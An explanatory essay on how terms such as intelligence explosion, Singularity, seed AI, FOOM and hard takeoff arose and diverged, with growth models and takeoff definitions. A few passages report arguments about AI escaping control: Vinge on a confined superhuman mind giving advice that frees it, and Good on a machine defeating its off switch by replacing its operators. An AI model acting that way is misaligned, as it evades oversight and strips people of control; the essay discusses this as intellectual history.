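# Intelligence explosion, Singularity, seed AI, FOOM and recursive self-improvement: what the terms mean and how their meanings changed

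## 1958 to 1993: the intelligence explosion and the Singularity

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, the gains accelerate, and human intelligence falls far behind. The idea dates from the 1950s. Later writers added the terms Singularity, seed AI, takeoff, FOOM and recursive self-improvement. Many people now treat these terms as synonyms, but the writers who introduced them meant different things.

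Most of these terms rest on the same feedback loop. People design computers and write the software that runs on them. A machine that did this work better than people could build a machine better than itself, and that machine could build a better one again. Four questions help to tell the terms apart:

- What improves? It might be one program, a series of separate machines, technology as a whole, or human minds.
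- Who does the improving? It might be people, people with machine help, or machines alone.
- Do the gains accelerate? Progress can feed on itself and still slow down, if each step is harder than the last.
- How long does it take? Answers run from hours to decades.

### Good's argument

The British statistician Irving John Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of that long essay concerns the brain, and how groups of neurons might store memory and meaning. The famous argument fills one paragraph:

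1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

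Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans in every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. A machine that beat every engineer at designing computers but was hopeless at everything else would not meet the definition, though it might well start the same loop of machines designing better machines.

Good also didn't explain why the machine could design something better than itself, and not just something better than people could build. David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing reasoning in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than people can design a better machine than any that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one better than itself, and similar reasoning applies to its successor.

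Even with that repair, "unquestionably" is too strong. The premises imply a series of better and better machines, but they don't specify how large each improvement is. If the first machine improved on its makers by 10 points on some scale, the next added 5 and the one after that 2.5, the series could continue forever without gaining more than 20 points in total. Chalmers noted that the argument also assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems.

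Good's paragraph does not include self-modification or speed, two ideas that readers now often attach to the phrase "intelligence explosion". His machine designs other machines and does not need to rewrite itself. He mentioned self-improvement only in an aside about a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself anyway, "by acquiring new equipment". He meant extra hardware, and did not mention a program editing its own code there. He also did not say how long the explosion would take.

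Good had said more a few years earlier, in a lecture at IBM in December 1958 that became a research report (Good 1959). He imagined a $100 million machine that could start designing a better one, at which point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He suspected that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, the world would go from no good machines to large numbers of excellent ones after "only a very short transition period". He wanted that period to be longer, and thought that simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers was especially important because it would give people a chance to adapt.

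Good's essay is usually dated to 1965, when the series *Advances in Computers* printed it, but he based it on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, completed a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. In it he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which had about 36 years left, but nobody did. In 1959 he had guessed that a merely "really useful" artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half.

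Good was also answering sceptics such as B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good thought this overlooked the intelligence explosion. If engineers could build such a machine, he argued, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He put its value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

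### Two remarks of von Neumann's

The mathematician John von Neumann came close to both ideas before Good published on perceptrons or ultraintelligence. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, later printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he asked whether an automaton could build something more complicated than itself. By "complication" he meant how difficult and involved a thing's operations are.

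Von Neumann pictured an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of parts, which it picks up and joins according to a stored description. He proposed that below a "critical size", probably millions of parts, automata can build only simpler automata. Above that size the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. This threshold reconciled the descent of living organisms from far simpler ones with observations that suggest complexity can only decrease. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and in general a builder must contain a complete description of its product as well as rules for assembling it.

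In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous machines, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) judged that von Neumann had come very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann did describe a runaway process, but it was one of automata building other automata. He did not require any of them to be more intelligent than a person or to get better at inventing designs. His example from nature was biological evolution, which is slow.

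The word "singularity" has a separate history. In mathematics, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, it means a point where a graphed equation runs off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician and friend of von Neumann's, used it in his obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958). He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. It is unclear from the sentence whether the word was von Neumann's or Ulam's. The passage describes technology in general accelerating, apparently still through human work, and does not mention intelligent machines.

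### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with greater-than-human intelligence. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. His own bibliography lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

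In the *Omni* piece, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point nobody could see past. He compared it to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Writers like himself, he said, could set an intelligible story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war held back progress in between. In the 2001 interview he explained that once something as intelligent as a human existed, "the creative impetus would not be from us", and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. Von Neumann had also thought the future would become unknowable, but he attributed this to technical progress in general, whereas Vinge attributed it to technology creating something smarter than people.

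He gave the fullest account at a NASA symposium in March 1993, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). It has four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
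- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the first of these routes is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He also allowed that the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might produce it first. Based on the trend in computer hardware, he wrote that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030".

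Vinge suggested that the change could be fast but did not commit to a speed. He argued that superhuman minds would speed up progress, including the creation of even more intelligent minds in even less time. He wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and mentioned a Greg Bear story in which it takes hours. He did not distinguish between hard and soft takeoff until 1998.

Vinge quoted Good's paragraph, including its proviso about docility, and wrote that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He did not think confinement would work either. Someone confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could surely, over years of their own time, come up with "helpful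 advice" that would incidentally set them free. He also thought that building rules into the machine's mind would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour the unrestricted versions.

The complaint is fair to the 1965 essay, which has little on control beyond that proviso, but it is less fair to Good, who in a 1959 report had already named "the extermination of the human race" as a possible outcome. In a 1970 text that Muehlhauser quotes, Good explained that an off switch might not help because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

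### One without the other

By Vinge's account, it would be a Singularity if biologists raised human intelligence far above anything alive today, even if no machine had designed anything. The loop of self-improvement might still never start, because the enhanced people might find the next enhancement too hard. Vinge plainly expected superhumanity to lead to an "intellectual runaway", since he called each of them "the essence of the Singularity". But that is a forecast about what superhuman minds would do, and it could be wrong.

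In the reverse case, a series of machines of Good's kind would each design a better one, and all would be as docile as he required. People could not follow the designs, but they could still predict a good deal, for instance that a disease they asked the machines to cure would probably get cured. Similarly, a weak chess player today cannot predict a chess program's next move but can be fairly sure who will win.

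Writers had suggested that the effects of ultraintelligent machines would be unpredictable well before Vinge's article in *Omni*. Good wrote that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way", and in 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, doubted that "a merely intelligent man" could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device. Good treated unpredictability as a likely consequence of the explosion, whereas Vinge chose the name "Singularity" because of it.

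### How the terms merged

In remarks that Elon University reproduces, Vinge called his vision "very narrow". He claimed only that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will soon follow, and that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Other writers used the term more loosely. In a 1989 story in *Analog* by Marc Stiegler, a character explains the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us, which is closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

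Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussion of the Singularity into three schools in a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
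| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction | Good, Yudkowsky |

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction of the kind that the event horizon rules out. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which would be false in an intelligence explosion. The chain-reaction figure states a condition that Good left out, which is that each improvement must trigger more than one other on average. If each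 triggered only half of another, one improvement would lead to about two in total, including the first, and the process would die away. Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when people mixed the schools together, and he named Vinge's as the original meaning of "Singularity".

Chalmers cited this taxonomy but still equated the two terms, which Yudkowsky objected to. He also described a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense draws on a separate argument, made by Ray Solomonoff in 1985, that Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and machines do the work. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The total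 time, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, approaches four years, though the laws of physics would stop the process before then. Chalmers treated the speed explosion as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or more intelligent without getting faster.

Chalmers defined the "core sense" of "singularity" as an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without any gain in speed, and used the word only in that sense from then on. This definition leaves out Vinge's unpredictability and allows the event to be slow. He stipulated that AI just above the human level should lead to AI far above it "within decades", though he thought "within years" was not unreasonable.

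Much popular writing also equates the intelligence explosion with the Singularity, but less carefully. The title of History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with Vinge's idea. The article's quotation from Good, like the one in Chalmers, stops just before his proviso that the machine be docile. The Alignment Forum still distinguishes the three schools, but the EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* gives "technological singularity" as another name for the explosion and describes a single AI reaching superhuman ability "by a process of recursive self-improvement". Good had mentioned a self-improving machine only in response to a science fiction story.

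## 1998 to 2015: seed AI, recursive self-improvement, hard takeoff and FOOM

Good's paragraph left out speed and self-modification. In September 1998, people on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for those who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, developed terms for both. Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later an economist at George Mason University, had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's Singularity idea. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion open to anyone followed, as Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

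### Hard and soft takeoff

On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message from Vinge to the list. It gives three possible outcomes: no Singularity (or none that anyone can recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. Vinge then ranked some more specific scenarios from most to least probable, while calling it "really foolish" to bet:

1. a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", apparently meaning one that starts in a network of very many small computers;
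2. no Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software;
3. technology that amplifies human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines grow into a single superorganism.

Vinge did not say how fast a hard takeoff would be, and there is no evidence that he coined either term. He had already used both in his written reply to the commentators, again without defining them. On 12 September Yudkowsky wrote that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time", so the takeoff metaphor was probably familiar on the list.

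In the written reply, Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a soft takeoff, which would be "ever so much safer". He worried most about a hard takeoff in the middle of an arms race. Two states, each convinced that the first to reach superhuman intelligence would win permanently, would take bigger and bigger risks as the race reached its final hours.

Vinge used "hard takeoff" to describe only the speed of the change. He wrote that each kind of takeoff could happen through many mechanisms, including advances in biotechnology, and his favourite scenario did not involve a program that rewrites itself.

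Vinge (2005) finally defined the terms in a conference talk. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might still argue afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He compared it to an avalanche or an earthquake, and suggested that it could start as a side effect of "some random, innocent experiment". In Roland Berger's undated interview *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, Vinge said a hard takeoff could last a few months, around twenty times as long. Under either definition of a hard takeoff, people would have no time to plan a response.

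Others were meanwhile tying the term "Singularity" to one mechanism, self-improvement. In 2004 Brian Atkins, a co-founder of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, commented on the blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* that a "rapidly self-improving process" could drive a hard takeoff. He wrote that people might then look back on a "period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed".

### Seed AI

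The self-improving process Atkins had in mind came from Yudkowsky. On 7 September 1998, during the same discussion, Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished web document also titled "The Art of Seed AIs". This is the earliest known use of "seed AI". In November 1999 he told the list that he had invented the term, but two days later he acknowledged that researchers in artificial life might have reinvented it with a different meaning.

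In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. In his description, it redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build nanotechnology.

In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky predicted that such a program would get stuck for a while and then improve very suddenly. It would be stuck while it could optimise pieces of itself but didn't understand how the whole fitted together. Once it understood its architecture, it could design new abilities, and there would be "a sharp snap upwards" from below human intelligence to above it.

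Part of Yudkowsky's argument concerned wasted hardware. Suppose the first crude seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it rewrites itself to be as efficient as the brain, it will need only 1% of its hardware to match its old intelligence, and it can use the other 99% to exceed it. He thought that if human programmers instead wrote very efficient code, the AI would have no such reserve and might stay at the human level for years, though he guessed ten at most. When someone objected in August 1999 that fixed hardware must limit any such process, he answered that the first seed AI would probably be so inefficient that its original machine would be enough for superhuman intelligence.

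The later texts are more cautious. In 2001 he published a long web document called *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI). That August, *Milestones for GISAI* set modest first goals. The parts should work in isolation, and then produce one thought together, with the programmers arranging every step in advance.

The fullest account is Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). It divides an AI's understanding of its own program into four stages:

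1. It can change code without changing what the code does, like a compiler that makes programs faster.
2. It can change algorithms because it knows what they are for. It would see, for instance, that two different ways of storing a list serve the same purpose.
3. It can connect simple measures of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to particular algorithms, and so can invent and test new ones.
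4. It understands how intelligence arises from the whole system, and can trace that understanding down to its own source code.

Yudkowsky added that even an AI at the fourth stage might invent things that are worse than what its programmers had already written.

Suppose the programmers write a routine that decides which memories to search, and the AI then rewrites it. The routine now depends partly on the AI's intelligence, so anything that later makes the AI smarter, including the programmers' work on another component, may enable it to rewrite the routine again. But this second rewrite might not make the AI smart enough for a third. If the AI has taken over only a few small components, the gains from its rewrites will be small compared with the programmers' contribution.

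Yudkowsky contrasted this with human culture, which he called "weakly self-improving". Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains acquiring it have stayed much the same. In a seed AI, which is "strongly self-improving", the improver also gets better. He did not conclude that growth would be explosive. Because the improver starts out very weak, he wrote, we cannot infer from human progress that early growth will be at least exponential or that later growth will be at most exponential. He described recursive self-improvement as a consequence of building a seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

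A seed AI is a narrower idea than Good's ultraintelligent machine because it has to understand and rewrite itself. Good's machine could work from textbooks and experiments without knowing how its own mind works. But Yudkowsky's seed AI can start far below human intelligence, while Good's machine surpasses every human from the beginning.

Later definitions are less precise about the programmers' role. In the 2002 text, human programmers do nearly all the work in the early stages. A wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, describes a seed AI that rewrites itself "without human intervention" and grows from minimal intelligence to the human level or beyond.

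### Self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" goes back at least to *Levels of Organization*, whose manuscript has a copyright date of 2002. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) also credits that text but dates it to 2007, when it appeared in a book. Earlier uses may well exist, since Yudkowsky had been writing about "self-enhancement" since 1998 and treated that word as interchangeable with "self-improvement".

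The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy separated the phrase from two weaker ones. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished three levels:

- **Self-modification** changes a program's code without making the program any better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves so that security software will not recognise them.
- **Self-improvement** makes the program perform better but leaves its basic method alone. A genetic algorithm, for example, breeds and tests many settings and keeps those that score well.
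- **Recursive self-improvement** makes the program better at improving itself. It can replace its whole method with a different one, and do so more than once. Yampolskiy had no real example to give. In his hypothetical one, a system that buys more memory does not qualify, but one that engineers a faster kind of memory might.

Applying a process to itself is not enough for recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy described a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, but after a few more there would be nothing left to gain, because each pass makes the program faster without giving it new ways to speed up code.

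Yampolskiy's definition is stricter than Yudkowsky's. He wrote that a true recursive self-improver would, in theory, escape diminishing returns, with improvements that become "more substantial with time". Yudkowsky's 2002 account left this open, so it would include an AI whose every redesign helped with the next, but by less and less, which Yampolskiy's definition would exclude. Yampolskiy was not consistent about this, because he also allowed for recursive systems that manage only a few fundamental improvements, or even one.

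He also used the term "indirect recursive improvement" for people developing AI with the help of AI, as opposed to the direct kind, in which the system makes all the changes. But he doubted that current research counted as *self*-improvement, since it was improving the tools but not the scientists.

In 2015 he called recursive self-improvement "a purely theoretical concept", but that is now out of date. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey systems that revise their own outputs, train on data they have generated and increasingly carry out AI research. Few of these systems resemble Yudkowsky's seed, which was meant to be a mind that could read its own source code. A modern language model's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers set by training, which neither people nor the model can read like a program.

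### FOOM

Hanson doubted that a seed AI could race ahead by itself. In an exchange of 8 September 1998, he drew three lessons from the history of human progress. First, smarter creatures are better at making improvements, but they use up the easy ones first. Second, big, easy improvements are very rare, and most growth comes from many small ones. Third, growth is social, in that "it is the whole world economy that is improving together". He asked why an isolated AI should find a long run of easy gains.

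Yudkowsky replied that the comparison did not hold because evolution improves people, whereas a seed AI improves itself. He expected breakthroughs followed by bottlenecks, as when modern humans appeared after a long period of slow change. Each gain in intelligence would either be large enough to make the next one possible or not, so progress would be either very easy or very hard. By 17 September Hanson thought Yudkowsky was the only person on the list willing to defend sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy.

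Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, and this made "foom" a term. The word imitates the sound of something suddenly catching fire, and one of Hanson's posts was titled "AI Go Foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Yudkowsky claimed that an AI would probably become vastly more capable than anything else in the world within weeks or hours, and that this would happen within a single project. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain gave one species an enormous advantage over all others. He argued that an AI could apply each improvement to itself immediately, without waiting to buy or sell anything. It would also gain little from trading with rivals, because a component of one mind would be unlikely to work in a mind of a different design.

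Hanson argued from economics. He imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so quickly that it expects to outgrow the world economy. Investors would be right to doubt this, he argued, because every company depends on tools and ideas from thousands of others, and its own inventions leak out or go on sale. Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s, had hoped for the same kind of loop, in which tools help make better tools. His team achieved a great deal but did not leave everyone else behind. Hanson thought AI's ability would likewise depend on a stock of knowledge and specialised parts too large for one team to produce, and that teams that shared would beat teams that worked alone.

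Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test, because a mouse speeds up only a small part of an engineer's work and leaves the engineer's brain unchanged. Hanson replied that new technologies often begin with incompatible designs, and that standards emerge later because sharing has advantages. He also credited much of the human advantage over other apes to culture, which is a way of sharing discoveries.

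Whether one team could get far ahead of everyone else depends partly on whether intelligence comes from a few deep insights or from a large amount of detail. A team could keep a few insights secret and build on them, but it could hardly produce all the detail alone. The history of AI gives both views some support. In 1998 Yudkowsky described AI's past as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures", but none of those wins had led to runaway improvement. EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that modified its own rules of thumb, came closest, but it ran out of improvements.

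This debate was about more than speed. In a 2008 article that Cunningham quotes, Hanson wrote that machine intelligence could shorten the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. That is arguably too fast for people to plan for, which would make it a hard takeoff by Vinge's looser test. But it would not be FOOM, because the whole economy would be growing, with no single project far ahead of the rest.

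| | Gains stay inside one project | Gains spread across many firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too fast for people to respond | FOOM, as Yudkowsky predicted | A hard takeoff without FOOM, such as a world economy that doubles every month |
| Over years or decades | One project slowly pulls ahead | A soft takeoff across the economy |

Location matters because it affects who is in control afterwards. If one AI ends up far more capable than everything else, the future depends mostly on that AI's goals. If thousands of firms advance together, laws, prices and competition still have some influence on the outcome.

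Many people now use the word without this distinction. According to the Alignment Forum, people sometimes casually call any AI takeoff "AI FOOM". A July 2026 *Der Spiegel* article, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), introduces the subject as self-optimising AI that could surpass humans "within a short time". This description includes FOOM's speed but not the idea that it happens in one place.

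### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mostly by analogy, and each could reject the other's analogies. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into something people could model. He quoted Anders Sandberg's 2010 remark that there was "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

Yudkowsky's central question was about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Investing in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms yields cognitive work, which a project can use to make larger, faster or better-designed minds. He asked how much improvement a given amount of that work produces, and whether further improvements take more work as the minds get better.

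A simple equation, which is not Yudkowsky's own, shows why the answer matters. Let *I* stand for an AI's ability to do AI research, and suppose that *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I*ᵏ, where a higher *k* means better returns. Each doubling of *I* then takes 2¹⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year:

- With *k* = ½, the second takes about 17 months and the third takes two years. Progress never stops, but the doublings keep getting slower.
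- With *k* = 1, every doubling takes a year.
- With *k* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, and the total approaches two years.

This counts against Yudkowsky's argument, made in 1998 and again in 2008, that a self-improving system will almost certainly either fizzle out or shoot upwards. Any value of *k* between 0 and 1 gives growth that does neither. A defender could answer that *k* would not stay fixed, because an AI that discovered a better architecture might find the next discovery easier. That may be so, but feedback alone does not guarantee it, so the claim needs its own evidence.

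Accelerating growth can also be slow. With *k* = 2 and a first doubling that takes 20 years, the whole process takes 40 years, which is a soft takeoff.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curves for the returns and check them against history, including the evolution of the human brain, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs. None of these involves a system redesigning itself, so they are only indirect evidence about the returns. Even a reliable estimate would not have settled the argument with Hanson, because the same curve could describe a single project or a whole industry whose members trade their discoveries.

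## 2014 to 2026: forecasters put numbers on takeoff

Vinge called a takeoff "hard" or "soft" depending on whether people would have time to respond, and his figures for a hard takeoff ranged from 100 hours to a few months. From 2014, writers who wanted to forecast a takeoff, or to tell afterwards which kind had happened, looked for measurable definitions.

### Bostrom, Christiano and Davidson

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's. In the summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories differ from Vinge's. Bostrom's moderate category would include both a hard takeoff of a few months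 and a soft takeoff of a few years, and a takeoff of three weeks would fall between his fast and moderate categories.

Applying Bostrom's definition requires agreement on when AI reached the human level and when it became superintelligent. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses economic statistics instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The test can miss gains in ability that have not yet raised output. An AI might be able to seize control of a country while growth figures still looked normal, because firms had not yet put it to much use.

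Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, again defined takeoff by what AI is able to do. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Slow adoption does not lengthen this takeoff, because tasks count once AI could automate them, even if people still do them. According to the blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he predicted that takeoff would last about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

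Davidson's three-year takeoff ends at AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines AGI as AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Only the period after AGI, a year or less, would count as takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

### The same history, slow and fast

Here is an imagined history:

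- In 2030, AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks.
- In 2040, it could automate all of them, but laws and habit keep most people in their jobs. World output goes on growing by 4% a year.
- In 2045, governments lift the restrictions and world output doubles within the year.
- In 2060, after a long series of small advances, someone builds a superintelligence.

| Definition | Start | End | Unit | Result |
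| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom | Human-level AI (2040) | Superintelligence (2060) | Time | 20 years, which is slow |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling of world output, if there is one | The first one-year doubling (2045) | World output | Fast, because no four-year doubling came first |
| Davidson | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks (2030) | AI could automate 100% (2040) | Time | 10 years, over three times as long as he predicted |

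A takeoff can be slow in technology and fast in GDP without any sudden change in the law governing it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a case in which AI progress gradually outpaces the rest of the economy but hardly affects total output until AI is close to transforming the economy.

A reply to that post shows that the result depends on how quickly AI output grows. If AI can replace human workers completely, total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a single year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100%, which already doubled the economy, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 12.5% to 125% of human output. The economy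 has grown only modestly before then, so the takeoff is fast.

### Speed and continuity

People also used "slow takeoff" to mean one without sudden jumps, but a takeoff can be continuous and still be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where your height would change continuously but the descent would still be terrifying. In Davidson's model, AI's abilities rise continuously as computing power grows and algorithms improve, yet the whole takeoff lasts only a few years. An AI that became 1% more capable every day would be nearly 38 times as capable after a year.

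A takeoff can also be slow and include a jump. One discovery might take AI from well below the human level to the human level overnight, and reaching superintelligence might then take another 50 years. Vinge's hard takeoff would be very fast and have no precursors. Continuous progress would produce weaker systems that could serve as a warning, but perhaps only weeks before the dangerous ones.

### The software intelligence explosion

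Several papers from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, were about whether progress would accelerate, which doesn't depend on how long or smooth a takeoff is. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI systems did all AI research but had no new hardware. By software they meant everything except the chips, including the design of the models, the training methods, the data and the tools that a model uses. A software intelligence explosion would occur if better software alone made progress faster and faster. Davidson had called this a "software-only singularity" in his 2023 report, a use of "singularity" that has little to do with Vinge's.

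They held hardware fixed because chip factories take years to build, while a better algorithm can run on existing chips. An explosion that needed no new chips could therefore happen very quickly. It would also undermine regulations that track AI by counting chips or measuring computing power.

Whether it happens depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson compare the two effects with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

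Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people. Software has doubled when improvements to it raise AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies on the same chips would. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle".

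A toy example shows the difference. In it, hardware is fixed, research effort is proportional to the level of software, and the first software doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Every doubling takes a year |
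| 2 | 12 months | about 8.5 months | 6 months | The whole series ends within about 41 months |

With *r* = 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for software to double, so the second doubling takes four times as much work as the first. The software doing that work is twice as good, so the second doubling takes twice as long. The process is recursive but not explosive, because each improvement helps to produce the next, but not by enough to keep up with the growing difficulty. With *r* = 2, the second doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much work as the first, so software that is twice as good finishes it in about 70% of the time the first took.

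*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, uses *r* for the power to which AI's ability is raised in the equation for its growth, like the *k* in the simple equation for returns on cognitive reinvestment. With *r* in Eth and Davidson's sense, *k* = 2 − 1/*r*. The two meanings of *r* are easy to confuse because both have a threshold at 1, but the numbers differ everywhere else. A value of 0.5 means linear growth for Eth and Davidson, and growth with the square of time in the later paper.

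### An explosion is a shape and a takeoff is a duration

The pattern in the toy example is the same whether the first doubling takes days or years. For *r* = 2, the series ends within about 41 days if the first doubling takes 12 days, and within about 41 years if it takes 12 years. The 41-year case is still an explosion, but it is a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

Human population growth is an example of a slow explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, point out that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth accelerated over two thousand years in much the way that *r* above 1 implies.

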